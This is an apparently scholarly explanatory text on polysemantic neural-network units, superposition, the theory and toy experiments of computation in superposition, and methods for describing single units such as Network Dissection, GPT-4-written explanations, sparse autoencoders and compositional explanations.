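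In an MLP layer, a rotation before the nonlinearity can destroy information. If two features with nonnegative values f₁ and f₂ are rotated by 45°, the two units receive the inputs 0.71(f₁ − f₂) and 0.71(f₁ + f₂). When the features are 0.2 and 0.8, or 0.4 and 0.6, the first input is negative and the second is 0.71. The ReLU turns both pairs into the activations (0, 0.71), so later layers cannot distinguish them. Giving each feature its own unit avoids this loss, which favors aligning features with units during training. This is how a privileged basis works in practice, and it makes rotation a weaker explanation for polysemantic MLP units. The same objection applies to ResNet50's next-to-last layer, which averages the outputs of ReLUs.

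The objection isn't decisive. When only one of the two features is active, the rotated layer loses nothing, since f₁ activates both units equally and f₂ activates only the second. The loss occurs only when both are active. Rare, independent features are very seldom active together, so the pressure to align them with units may be too weak to matter.

Finally, a unit may combine features because the network's calculation requires the combination. A network can multiply x by y using the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, with some units responding to the sum and others to the difference. Each unit would look polysemantic to someone looking only for x and y, even though the network has enough units to represent the two quantities separately.

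### Splitting units

If a shortage of units causes polysemanticity, adding units should reduce it. *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters* (Kong, Subramanian and colleagues, 2025) tested this while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed, so that no improvement could come from extra weights. The simplest task was a logical formula that is true if at least one of its eight clauses is true. Each clause is true if its four inputs are all on, and no two clauses share an input.

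A network with eight hidden ReLU units reached 78.7% accuracy. Kong and colleagues then replaced each unit with two, divided its inputs between them, removed the smallest weights to compensate for the additional output connections, and trained the network further. Accuracy rose to 88.7% when they divided the inputs at random and to 99.4% when they kept the inputs of each clause together.

Kong and colleagues see this as support for the superposition hypothesis, but the original network wasn't strictly short of units. A ReLU unit with four weights of 1 and a bias of −3 computes one clause exactly for inputs of 0 and 1, so eight units are enough for eight clauses. That solution needs only 32 of the network's 256 input weights. The network had room for it, but training didn't find it, so the result looks at least as much like an accident of training as the effect of a shortage of units.

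The 99.4% figure is also partly due to information the original network didn't have, because splitting by clause encodes which inputs belong together. The gain from random splitting is cleaner evidence but smaller, perhaps because a random split often breaks up clauses. If each unit's 32 inputs are divided into random halves, the chance that at least one of the eight units keeps a given clause whole is only about 57%.

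Other results fit a shortage better. The gains were larger for networks with fewer units, and they grew with the number of clauses up to about 16, then levelled off. Splitting also helped small image classifiers, mostly the narrow ones, and on the image dataset CIFAR-100 it helped more when the network had more classes to distinguish. Having more units was not enough on its own, since networks with the same number of split units and nonzero weights, but with overlapping sets of inputs, generally did worse. All of these networks were small, and Kong and colleagues leave transformers to future work.

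### Two different limits

A unit that responds to cat faces, car fronts or cat legs computes an "or", which a single threshold unit can do because "or" is linearly separable for any number of features. Polysemanticity therefore doesn't result from a single unit's inability to compute XOR. If the InceptionV1 unit computed the XOR of cat faces and car fronts, it would not respond to an image containing both, and its reported responses don't imply that it behaves this way.

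Some units with several concepts in their descriptions respond to a specific combination of those concepts rather than to any one of them. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reproduces a figure by Mu and Andreas in which some units of a vision model respond to conjunctions or other simple Boolean functions of concepts, while many others respond to seemingly unrelated concepts. "Water and not blue", for example, combines two concepts in a single description and is linearly separable.

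One can replace a unit that computes an "or" with several simpler units, one for each alternative. *DUNE* (2026) does this with trained networks. It creates one subunit per concept and assigns each input weight to the concepts that clearly depend on it most. If no concept stands out, it divides the weight equally. The aim is to make each subunit respond to one concept while the network as a whole behaves as before.

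The output of a unit that computes an "or" doesn't show which alternative was present. Other units can partly supply that information. Suppose one threshold unit detects "cat or car" and another detects "cat or dog". A cat activates both, a car only the first, and a dog only the second. A threshold unit in the next layer can detect any one of the three, because "both", "first but not second" and "second but not first" are all linearly separable. But a picture of a car and a dog also activates both units, so the next layer's cat detector activates even though there is no cat.

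Replacing the units of the next layer with richer ones can't correct this mistake, because the two pictures produce identical activations. Adding a third unit to the first layer can. With XOR it is the other way round in one respect, since a single richer unit is enough even without any additional units. The two limits can occur separately or together:

| | Few units | Many units |
| --- | --- | --- |
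| Threshold units | One hidden unit can't compute XOR, and if cats and cars must both pass through it, it can signal only "cat or car". | Two hidden units are enough for XOR, and a layer with separate units for cats, cars and dogs confuses none of them. |
| Richer units | One SiLU unit computes XOR, but if a layer has no other unit, everything else the network needs from that layer must share it. | A wide layer of gated units has neither limit, though accidents of training may still make some units polysemantic. |

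A unit with graded output can store several features that would otherwise need a threshold unit each, but a threshold unit in the next layer may not be able to read each of them. If a unit's activation is cat + 2·car, where each feature is 0 or 1, the activation is 0, 1, 2 or 3. Each value identifies one combination, so a sufficiently complicated decoder can recover both features perfectly. With weights of 1, 2, 4 and so on, a precise enough unit could store ten features in 1,024 distinct levels. A threshold unit in the next layer can read "car" from the first example with a cutoff of 1.5, but it can't read "cat", because the "yes" values 1 and 3 alternate with the "no" values 0 and 2. No single cutoff separates them, for the same reason that no line separates the cases of XOR.

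Step 3 of the argument from XOR therefore depends more on how many features a network needs and how many units it has than on how powerful each unit is. A polysemantic unit is also a milder obstacle to step 4 than XOR might suggest. "Active for cat faces, car fronts or cat legs" correctly describes when the unit responds, and it becomes a problem only if the list is very long or leaves out weak responses that the network relies on.

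## Computing many combinations with few units

A network that needs many combinations of features is limited both by what each unit can compute and by how many units it has. One ReLU unit can compute the AND of two features, which a later layer needs, together with the features themselves, to read their XOR. But if each unit handles one pair, covering every pair of 1,000 features takes 499,500 units, about thirty times the number in a 16,000-unit layer.

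Alternatively, each unit can contribute to many ANDs, and each AND can draw on many units. Researchers call this computation in superposition. The layer computes more functions than it has units, whereas the toy models in the previous section mostly stored existing features.

### Sharing units among pairs

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, construct a layer that makes every pairwise AND readable:

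1. Each unit receives a random subset of the features, with weight 1 on the features in its subset and 0 on the rest.
2. Each unit has a bias of −1. Its activation is therefore the number of active features in its subset minus one, or 0 if fewer than two are active.
3. To read "a AND b", one averages the activations of all the units whose subsets contain both a and b.

A small example has seven features, A to G, and seven units. Each feature is assigned a subset of the units, and the subsets are hand-picked so that each of the 21 pairs of features shares exactly two units.

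| Unit | Subset | Activation when A and B are active | Activation when A, B and C are active |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | C, E, F, G | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | A, D, F, G | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | A, B, E, G | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | A, B, C, F | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | B, C, D, G | 0 | 1 |
| 6 | A, C, D, E | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | B, D, E, F | 0 | 0 |

When only A and B are active, the reading for AB is the average of units 3 and 4, which is 1. The reading for AC, from units 4 and 6, is 0.5, although C is absent. The reading for EG, from units 1 and 3, is also 0.5, although both E and G are absent. No reading for a false AND is higher than 0.5, so a cutoff of 0.75 gives all 21 ANDs correctly from seven units, provided that at most two features are active.

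With A, B and C active, the three true pairs each get a reading of 1.5. But AE gets a reading of 1 from units 3 and 6, which is a false alarm because E is absent. Five other pairs produce the same false alarm. A cutoff of 1.25 would reject all six, but it would also miss every true pair when only two features are active.

Larger random layers have fewer false alarms because each reading averages more units. Suppose there are 1,000 features and 10,000 units, and each unit receives each feature with a probability of 5%. Each unit receives about 50 features, and each pair of features shares about 25 units. If A and C are active and B is not, a unit shared by A and B is wrongly active only if it also receives C. The false reading for AB therefore averages 0.05, and it reaches 0.5 in only about one case in ten million. This layer covers all 499,500 pairs with a fiftieth of the units used by the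 one-per-pair design. It still depends on few features being active at once. With ten active features, the average false reading for a pair with one member present rises to 0.45.

### What the theorems guarantee

Hänni and colleagues require that, for every pair of features, some weighted sum of the activations be within a fixed error ε of the correct answer, 0 or 1, on every input with at most s active features. This is stricter than requiring a cutoff that usually works. The number s stays fixed as the total number of features, m, grows.

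If each feature has its own input, a layer of about log⁸m/ε² units is enough, ignoring a constant factor. That grows more slowly than any power of m. If the features arrive in superposition, along overlapping directions, the width is about √m/ε² times further logarithmic factors. The layer needs more units in this case because each unit also adds up small errors in reading the features of its subset. (The paper's abstract gives m^(2/3) for this task, which is the exponent in its theorem on deep networks.)

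The logarithmic factors make these guarantees useless at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that log⁸m is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features, using logarithms to base 2. With ε = ¼, the formula gives 4 × 10¹¹ units, only slightly fewer than the 5 × 10¹¹ needed for one unit per pair. For 1,000 features, log⁸m is about 97 million before dividing by ε², roughly 200 times the number of pairs. Natural logarithms reduce this to about 5 million, which is still about ten times the number of pairs.

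The construction performs much better than its guarantee. The layer needs only 10,000 units because the calculation allows rare mistakes. When two features are active, about a billion cases involve reading a pair with only one member present, and roughly a hundred of these would produce false positives. The theorem has to rule out every such error, for every pair and every permitted input.

Several such layers in a row need a way to stop errors from accumulating. Hänni and colleagues insert correction layers that round each reading, so that values below ⅓ become 0 and values above ⅔ become 1. They state that a network with about m^(2/3)s² units per layer, again ignoring logarithmic factors, can then imitate a sparse logical circuit with m gates per layer on almost all permitted inputs. Shi and colleagues caution that this result rests on a proof sketch with draft material. In GPT-2, small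 changes to an activation vector often have almost no effect on the output, which Hänni and colleagues call weak evidence that later layers correct errors.

### Random layers

Hänni and colleagues prove that a layer with random weights drawn from a normal distribution, and no biases, also makes all pairwise ANDs readable at a width of about 1/ε² times logarithmic factors, so the weights don't have to be designed.

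The readout for "a AND b" adds the activations of units whose weights for a and b have the same sign and subtracts the activations of the other units. If only a is present, the sign of b's weight doesn't affect a unit's activation, so the two groups cancel on average. If both are present, weights with the same sign reinforce each other and weights with opposite signs partly cancel. With weights of standard deviation 1 and no other active features, the average activation is 0.80 in the first group and 0.33 in the second, and this difference is the signal. With 10,000 units and the readout scaled so that it gives 1 when both features are present, the typical error is 0.03 or 0.04.

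Other active features add noise and also weaken the signal. With the same scaling, a true pair gives a reading of only about 0.35 when eight other features are active. The detailed proof handles this by assuming that all inputs have nearly the same length, which for separate features means the same number of active ones. Without that assumption, the proof needs a three-layer network, where the extra layers equalise the lengths.

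Hänni and colleagues suggest that this result could explain the XORs Marks found with probes. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it constructs each readout from known weights, while a probe must learn one from a limited number of noisy examples.

### Storing features and computing them

None of these constructions shows the minimum number of units needed. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) proves a lower limit for a related task. A network receives m features and must compute m′ ANDs, each of a specified pair of features, and output them in a specified order. The same architecture must be able to perform every version of this task, with only its parameters changing between versions.

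The proof counts parameter settings. m′ ANDs can come in m′! orders, and each order needs its own setting, so specifying an order takes at least log₂(m′!) bits. For the 499,500 pairs of 1,000 features, that is about 8.7 million bits, or 1.1 million weights at 8 bits each, which fit in a square matrix about 1,045 wide. In general, a network with a fixed number of square layers and a fixed number of bits per weight needs a width of at least about √(m′ log m′).

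The argument doesn't depend on the nonlinearity, so it applies to SiLU and gated units as well as ReLU units. The theorem about XOR doesn't hold for some richer units, but this limit still does. A weaker version without the order still requires a number of bits proportional to m′ if the task includes at most half of all possible pairs.

| Task | Conditions | Units, ignoring constant factors |
| --- | --- | --- |
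| Store m′ features | a fixed number active at once | log m′ |
| Make all ANDs of m features readable | at most s active, each feature with its own input | log⁸m/ε² |
| Make all ANDs of m features readable | at most s active, features in superposition | √m/ε², times logarithmic factors |
| Compute any chosen list of m′ ANDs in order | two active | at least √(m′ log m′); √m′ · log m′ is enough |

Storing features takes far fewer units than computing with them. A layer needs only a fixed number of extra units each time the number of stored features doubles, but it needs about 1.4 times as many units to compute twice as many ANDs.

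Adler and Shavit also give a network that nearly reaches their limit. It assigns each AND a random set of units and sends both of the AND's inputs to that set. A bias of −1 ensures that only units receiving both inputs stay active. Averaging over the set gives the answer, and later steps remove the noise caused by overlapping sets. This works well for features that take part in few ANDs. For features that take part in many, the network gives each feature its own reusable set of units, much as Hänni and colleagues do.

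This exact construction allows two active features. Allowing v of them multiplies the width by v·2ᵛ·log m, and for ten active features v·2ᵛ alone is more than 10,000. Some limit on the number of active features is probably unavoidable. Adler and Shavit report Ryan Williams's observation that computing such ANDs in a single layer with even slightly shared units, and with no limit on how many features are active, would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture in complexity theory.

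The lower bound applies to an architecture that can perform every task in the family, so it implies little about any one trained network. Adler and Shavit state that a particular function may have a much shorter description. The all-pairs layers are an example. With inputs in superposition, their width grows roughly as the fourth root of the number of ANDs, well below the square root in the bound. This is consistent with the bound because "all pairs, in a fixed order" is a single task, so no bits are needed to select it. The width also excludes the readouts, which identify the pairs.

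We therefore can't calculate n²/log n for a trained layer of 16,384 units and conclude that it computes at most 19 million features. Adler and Shavit suggest that their argument might extend to language models if training on differently shuffled versions of a text collection always produced sufficiently different functions. They don't prove that it does, and the result would still concern what an architecture can learn rather than what one model has learned.

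### Whether training finds such codes

Elhage and colleagues gave the first trained example, a network that outputs the absolute value of each of its inputs. The inputs were sparse and could be positive or negative. An absolute value takes two ReLU units, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). For features that are 0 or 1, |a − b| is XOR. Without sharing, the network would need two hidden units per input, but it had fewer hidden units than inputs and shared them.

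Shi and colleagues describe one of the tricks the network learned. A unit that helps compute one output may also raise an unrelated output, which a second unit then lowers by a larger amount. If the first unit adds 1 and the second subtracts 2, the sum is −1, which a ReLU on the output turns into the correct answer, 0.

A later and larger example led to a dispute. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 50 ReLU units on 100 sparse features, with a target of x + ReLU(x) for each feature. The units added their output to a 1,000-dimensional residual stream, in which each feature had a fixed random direction. The obvious solution is to compute ReLU for half the features and leave it out for the rest. An active feature is equally likely to have any value between −1 and 1, so leaving out its ReLU gives an average squared error of ⅙,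 and doing so for half the features gives 0.083 per feature. The trained network did better, apparently by computing 100 functions with 50 units. Braun and colleagues were unsure whether this was computation in superposition, because they suspected the solution depended less on sparsity than it should.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found a different source for the advantage. The random directions in the residual stream overlap slightly, typically by about 0.03, so reading a feature back from the stream also picks up a little of the others. The units therefore had two jobs, computing ReLU and correcting this leakage. Bhagat and colleagues showed that the task is equivalent to training the 50 units alone on

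y = ReLU(x) + Mx

where the matrix M contains the overlaps. Without M, the network no longer did better than the obvious solution on sparse inputs. A random M worked almost as well as the original, and up to a point a larger M gave a lower loss. A network trained with M also lost its advantage as soon as training continued without it, so M wasn't merely helping training find a good solution. The leakage between features that the trained units produced was strongly correlated with M. Sharing units normally causes errors, but here many of them matched what the target already contained.

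This is good evidence against the original interpretation, but the replacement interpretation is incomplete. A set of weights derived from M alone did better than the obvious solution but not as well as the trained network. Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single training runs.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual stream, which also removed M, and changed how error was measured. With the usual squared error, the network again computed half the features and ignored the rest. When they minimised the fourth power of the error instead, it computed all 100 about equally well. The fourth power penalises large errors more. For example, errors of 0 and 1 on two features have a smaller sum of squares than two errors of 0.75 (1 against 1.13), but a larger sum of fourth powers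 (1 against 0.63). Every exponent above 2 that they tried had the same effect.

The loss was about 28 times lower than that of the obvious solution. Because the loss depends on the fourth power of the error, this corresponds to errors about 2.3 times smaller. The outputs were systematically too low, at about 81% of the correct value when one feature was active. This reduces leakage into the outputs that should be 0.

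The trained network uses a simple code. Each feature has a large positive weight, about 0.34, on 5 to 7 of the 50 units and a weight near zero on the others. Each unit has large weights for 10 to 12 features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this code by placing the activations that one feature produced on the units of another. In every pair they tested, the second feature then had the strongest output. They also rebuilt the network from a list of which weights are large and three numbers: a value for the large weights, a value for the small ones, and a scale for the output. The rebuilt network's loss was only 1.13 times that of the trained network.

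Training can therefore find such codes, at least in small networks and under some measures of error. The failure with squared error is probably related to the outputs, which, unlike those of the absolute-value network, have no ReLU to remove negative interference. Language models train on neither loss, so these results don't predict whether they learn such codes. The task is also simpler than computing pairs, because each output depends on only one feature.

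There is less evidence on pairs. Shi and colleagues describe later work in which Adler, Alistarh and Shavit trained small two-layer networks on formulas made of ANDs. That work found that the networks routed the inputs of an AND to shared sets of units, as in the designed network. *Compressed Computation* (2025) describes dense circuits in a toy model of the all-pairs task. It limits the number of units but not the number of parameters, and does not come close to Adler and Shavit's bounds.

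### Reading a shared code

Each unit in the designed layers has a short, exact rule. Unit 4 in the small example is active when at least two of A, B, C and F are present, and its activation is the number present minus one. An activation of 1 therefore means that exactly two of these features are present, but they could be any of six pairs. If unit 3 is also active and every other unit is inactive, the pair must be AB. In the layer with 10,000 units, a unit with 50 features is active for any of 1,225 pairs.

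The usual ways of studying a single unit work badly here. A unit activates most strongly on inputs where three or more of its features are present, and the readings are least reliable on those same inputs. Ablation reveals little, because setting one of a pair's 25 units to zero lowers the reading only from 1 to 0.96. An experimenter might conclude that the unit does nothing, although it makes a small contribution to over a thousand ANDs.

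Step 4 of the argument from XOR is still false for these networks if reading a unit includes reading its weights. The units each pair shares, and so the whole code, can be worked out from the rules of all the units together. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim give an account of this form, but the individual units matter little in it. When they replaced the network's own assignment of features to units with an artificial one that kept overlaps small, the rebuilt network performed just as well. The particular 11 features a unit serves therefore have no significance of their own, and a correct list of them explains something only as one row of the complete table.

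The researchers also knew the features in these toy models because they had designed the inputs. Someone studying a unit in a language model sees only that many different texts activate it, and would have to work out the features before stating the unit's rule.

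## How well individual units can be described

To infer which features a trained network uses, researchers run it on a large collection of images or texts, record one unit's activation on each, and look at the inputs with the highest activations. A person or a language model then describes what these inputs have in common. To test the description, the researchers use it to predict the unit's activations on other inputs and compare the predictions with the actual activations. This tests whether the description predicts when the unit is active, but not how that activity affects the rest of the network.

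### Scoring a description

Network Dissection, which David Bau and colleagues published in 2017, automated the process for image models. It needs images in which people have labelled every pixel with concepts such as "water" or "dog". Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, set out the procedure in a general form:

1. Record the unit's activation at every position in every image. (The units in these models apply the same weights at each position, so each produces a map of activations.)
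2. Stretch the map to the size of the image and keep only the pixels in the unit's highest 0.5% of activations.
3. Compare these pixels with the pixels that carry each concept's label.
4. Describe the unit by the concept that overlaps most.

The measure of overlap is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. Bau's team counted a unit as a detector if its best IoU was above 0.04. This threshold is stricter than it sounds because the cutoff in step 2 keeps scores low. If a concept covers 5% of all pixels and the unit's top 0.5% lie entirely inside it, the IoU is only 0.1. Mu and Andreas found an average best IoU of 0.059 across the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of ResNet-18, an image classifier.

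Bau's team also tested whether individual units matched concepts better than random mixtures of units did. They rotated a layer of the image classifier AlexNet at random, so that each new axis mixed all the old units. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by about 80%, although the rotation preserved all the information in the layer. We would expect this drop if the layer has a privileged basis.

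For text, no labelled collection covers everything a unit might respond to. In 2023 Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI therefore used GPT-4 to describe the MLP units of GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019. They gave GPT-4 excerpts that strongly activated a unit, with the activation next to each token, and asked for a short description. They then gave GPT-4 only the description and other excerpts, and asked it to guess the activation at each token. Each description's score was the correlation between the guesses and the real activations. Of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 MLP units, just over 1,000 had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, and most descriptions scored poorly.

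A unit may score poorly because it has no short description, because GPT-4 failed to find one that exists, or because the description is right but the guesses based on it are wrong. A fairly good score can also be misleading. If a unit is equally active for two rare, unrelated features and its description mentions only one, perfect predictions from that description still have a correlation of about 0.71 with the real activations on random text. If the description mentions one of three such features, the correlation is 0.58.

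### From features to units

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* works in the opposite direction, starting from a feature and looking for units that detect it. The research team labelled text for more than 100 features and trained probes that could use at most k units of a layer, in seven language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. With k = 1, the probe amounts to a cutoff on a single unit. The team scored each probe on new text by F1, which combines precision P, the share of the probe's "yes" answers that are correct, with recall R, the share of the feature's occurrences that it finds:

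F1 = 2PR/(P + R)

Features of whole passages often seemed to have a dedicated unit, mostly in the middle layers. There were units for French, US patent documents and the programming language Go. Many programming languages use the word "return", but the Go unit was active on it only in Go code.

Word pairs such as "social security" were instead represented by several units together. Three units in one layer were each more active on this pair than on pairs with only one of the two words, but each was also active on many unrelated phrases. Because those unrelated phrases differed from unit to unit, adding the three activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else. The seven-unit layer in the previous section identifies pairs of features in a similar way. The paper suggests that word pairs suit this kind of code because only one pair can end at any given token, so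 different pairs never interfere with each other.

Units that seemed to detect a particular word pair also responded to many other phrases. The results looked much cleaner at first because the test data for each of 21 pairs contained only the pair itself and phrases that shared one of its words, and many single units distinguished these almost perfectly. The team found the other phrases only when they ran the models on much more text. A list of the examples that activated a unit most strongly would not have shown how many there were either. One unit in the smallest model responds to "prime factors" and many other phrases, but in 10 billion tokens of text, 16 of its 20 strongest activations were on German words beginning with "Schönhe".

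A description can also score well despite frequent exceptions. A unit for the titles of research papers had an F1 above 0.95, yet titles accounted for less than half of its activations. This can happen when the test data contain far more titles than ordinary text does. For example, if a unit is active on every title token and on 1% of all other tokens, its precision is 99% in a test set where half the tokens belong to titles, but about 50% in ordinary text where 1% do. The unit for paper titles turned out to be active on section titles too, so a slightly broader description was enough.

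Other descriptions changed when the team looked at more evidence. Units that appeared to detect the names of athletes in particular sports turned out to respond to the vocabulary of those sports generally, except the supposed hockey unit, which seemed to detect Canadian topics. The team considers it extremely difficult to prove that any unit has only one meaning, because a unit may also respond to something so rare that no sample includes it.

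### Units against learned directions

In 2023 Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic compared the 512 MLP units of a one-layer transformer with 4,096 directions learned by a sparse autoencoder. A rater looked at examples from across the activation range of each unit or direction and scored, out of 14, how confidently and specifically they could explain them. The median score was 12 for the directions and 0 for the units, which means the rater couldn't even form a hypothesis about a typical unit. Part of this gap may come from the network's small size, which could force its units to share more features than the units of a large network do.

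Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, made a comparison without written descriptions. They took texts or words in k known categories, such as nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and estimated the distribution of each unit's activations on each category. The separability score measures how distinct these distributions are:

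D = √[(H(M) − average of H(fᵢ)) / log₂ k]

Here fᵢ is the distribution for category i, M is the average of the k distributions, and H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. D is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. For example, with two categories and a unit that is either on or off, D is about 0.34 if the unit is on for 70% of one category and 30% of the other, and about 0.60 if it is on for 84% and 16%.

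The averages for Gemma 2 2B, a small open language model from Google, were:

| Categories | Model's own entries | SAE, 16,000 directions | SAE, 65,000 directions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Parts of speech | 0.343 | 0.539 | 0.600 |
| News topics | 0.366 | 0.650 | 0.709 |
| Emotions | 0.322 | 0.431 | 0.446 |
| Encyclopedia topics | 0.405 | 0.621 | 0.680 |
| Types of name | 0.308 | 0.581 | 0.621 |

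An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gave similar results. But the SAE directions were far from perfectly specialised. Fereidouni and colleagues took the 80 most active directions for each of four parts of speech. For the smaller SAE, about 18% of all the directions in these sets were in all four, compared with about 38% for the model's own entries.

We can learn less about units from this comparison than the paper's title suggests. Fereidouni and colleagues use "neurons" to mean entries of the hidden state after the last block has added its output. These entries belong to the residual stream, which has no privileged basis, so there was little reason to expect them to separate the categories well. Bricken's team compared SAE directions with actual MLP units, so their result is more relevant here, even though their network was tiny.

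The score also favours directions that are rarely active. Fereidouni and colleagues assign D = 1 whenever all of a direction's activity falls in one category, as it must if the direction is active on only one text. D can also be 1 for a unit that responds to every category, as long as it responds to each at a different level. They accept such a unit as arguably monosemantic (having a single meaning) because its activation identifies the category, but no single label could describe it.

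SAEs also need their own control. Shi and colleagues report that SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several common evaluations. An SAE can therefore beat a layer's units on such a test without having found the network's features.

### Coherent examples from random directions

Tests with random directions had already raised a similar doubt about top examples. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at one entry of the final hidden state of BERT, a language model from 2018. Its top examples were questions about the meaning of songs when the text came from the website Quora, sentences about dated historical events when it came from Wikipedia, and sentences about people taking objects out of pockets and briefcases when it came from novels.

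To find out how common this was, the researchers showed annotators sets of ten sentences without revealing how they had chosen each set. Each set contained the top examples for one of BERT's 768 entries, the top examples for a random direction, or random sentences. Two annotators judged each set.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets | Both found a pattern | They disagreed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
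| One entry of the hidden state | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| A random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| Random sentences | 29 | 14% | 38% |

A coherent list of top examples is therefore no evidence that an entry is more meaningful than a random direction. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute much of the effect to BERT placing similar sentences close together. The sentences farthest out in almost any direction are then likely to be neighbours, and so similar. Each of the four text collections also occupied its own region, which explains why the patterns changed with the collection. Annotators may have imagined some of the patterns, since one annotator recorded 40 patterns for 25 sets.

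These results leave open whether MLP units are better than random directions, because BERT's entries, like those in the 2026 comparison, are not units in the strict sense. When Bau's team rotated a layer of actual units in an image classifier, the original units did much better than the random axes. But the warning about top examples applies to units too, as the "Schönhe" unit shows.

One reply is to test every description on fresh data, preferably of a different kind, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend. Another is to look at the full range of activations, which they also did. For each entry, they divided the sentences into five equal groups by activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group. By chance, 1.7% of entry-word pairs would show such a trend. In the separate collections, 23% to 30% of pairs showed one, and 1.9% showed one in all four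 collections, where chance would give almost none. Some entries thus had a stable relationship to certain words that the lists of top sentences did not reveal.

### Weak and negative activations

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) applied the same idea to image models in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*. They divided each unit's nonzero activations into five ranges and searched separately for the best description of each range, allowing up to three concepts joined by logical operators. One unit responded to streets in all five ranges, with the settings becoming more specific as its activation rose. Another responded to windmills, closets and amusement parks, each in a different range.

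In a network with ReLU units, the lowest activation range received an uninformative description, such as "black or blue or grey", 93% of the time. La Rosa and colleagues found the same descriptions when they ran their method on untrained networks, so the search returns them even when the network has learned nothing. Yet the lowest range also had the highest average IoU, 0.27, compared with 0.09 for the highest range, because broad descriptions easily overlap with weak, widespread activity. An IoU score therefore means little without an untrained network's score in the same range for comparison.

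In a layer without ReLU, by contrast, 95% of descriptions were uninformative in the middle range, around zero, but only 5% were uninformative in the most negative and most positive ranges. Strongly negative activations were as likely as strongly positive ones to have a specific description, yet a list of top examples omits the negative ones completely. This matters for current language models, whose gated units can be strongly negative. In 2024 the research organisation Transluce published automatic descriptions for the units of Llama 3.1 8B that treat each unit's positive and negative activations separately.

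Units also seem less coherent when more of their activation range is examined. Mu and Andreas judged 31% of units polysemantic from their highest activations. La Rosa and colleagues judged about 85% polysemantic when all five descriptions of a unit had to be related, though they call these judgements subjective. The increase may partly reflect the stricter test. If each of five descriptions independently had a 69% chance of being coherent, about 84% of units would have at least one incoherent description.

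### Descriptions with AND, OR and NOT

A single label may be wrong even for a unit with a simple meaning. Network Dissection labels unit 106 of ResNet-18 "bullring", with an intersection over union (IoU) of only 0.05. Mu and Andreas let the description combine up to ten concepts with AND, OR and NOT, which raises the IoU to 0.17. The longer description includes bullrings, pitches, tennis courts, baseball fields and several other places, but excludes football fields and railings. A person can see that the unit responds to sports fields in general, apart from football fields.

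No computer can check every combination of 1,105 concepts, so Mu and Andreas built the formulas gradually. At each step, they combined each of the ten best formulas with every available concept and kept the ten best results. The average IoU across all units rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. The increase alone is weak evidence, because allowing longer formulas can never lower the best possible score, and with so many concepts some additions will fit by chance.

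They also examined 128 of the units by hand. In 88 they found a meaningful combination of concepts, which fell into three kinds:

- In 50 units, the concepts were obviously related, for example different kinds of tower.
- In 28 units, the concepts shared something that had no label of its own. "Cradle or bus or fire escape" turned out to be a detector of vertical rails.
- In 10 units, the formula narrowed a concept down, as in "water or river, but not blue".

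The remaining 40 units responded to at least some unrelated concepts.

A long formula counts as understanding when it leads to a shorter rule that covers new cases. The rule "vertical rails", for example, predicts that the unit will respond to a prison window, which isn't in the formula. If no such rule exists, the formula may still accurately summarize the unit's activity, as "cat faces, car fronts or cat legs" does, but it doesn't predict how the unit will respond to concepts outside the list. Replacing human labels with labels from a model, as *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) does, enlarges the vocabulary and might supply a missing word such as "rails".

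A description can have a high IoU without explaining what a unit does. Mu and Andreas also studied a network that reads two sentences and decides whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Of the four example units they print, the one they call unclear has by far the highest IoU, 0.586. Its formula requires the first sentence to contain a noun and the second not to contain "sleeping", "alone" or "nobody". Nearly every pair of ordinary sentences satisfies this. If a unit is active on 58% of inputs, a description that fits every input has an IoU of 0.58.

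The unit may be clearer than it looks. "Sleeping" and "nobody" are the two words most strongly associated with contradiction in the training data, and the unit's output weight counts against the answer "contradiction". Its activity could well indicate that the usual signs of a contradiction are absent. The formula makes sense only together with the output weight, which a score based on activity ignores.

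Units with good descriptions don't necessarily help the network perform well. In the image classifier, units with a higher IoU tended to be active on images that the network classified correctly (the correlation was 0.31). In the sentence network, the correlation was −0.60. Many of its describable units detected crude shortcuts, such as the word "man" appearing in the first sentence but not in the second.

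### What these methods would make of XOR

The shortcut about "man" is the function "first but not second", which one of the hidden units in the "but not" network computes. A formula with AND and NOT describes this function exactly, but a search that adds one concept at a time could never find a correct formula for a unit that computed the whole XOR.

The reason is that every formula built in this way is linearly separable in its concepts. Suppose a threshold unit with weighted sum s and threshold θ computes the formula so far, and M is a number larger than any possible difference between s and θ. For a new concept c, which is 1 or 0, the extended formulas are also single threshold units:

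- "formula OR c" is s + Mc > θ
- "formula AND c" is s + Mc > θ + M
- "formula AND NOT c" is s − Mc > θ

Starting from a single concept, the search can therefore reach only functions that a threshold unit could compute. XOR requires joining two compound formulas, as in "(A and not B) or (B and not A)". (The search could still succeed by luck if the vocabulary had a separate label for things that are both A and B, since "A or B, but not that" is XOR.)

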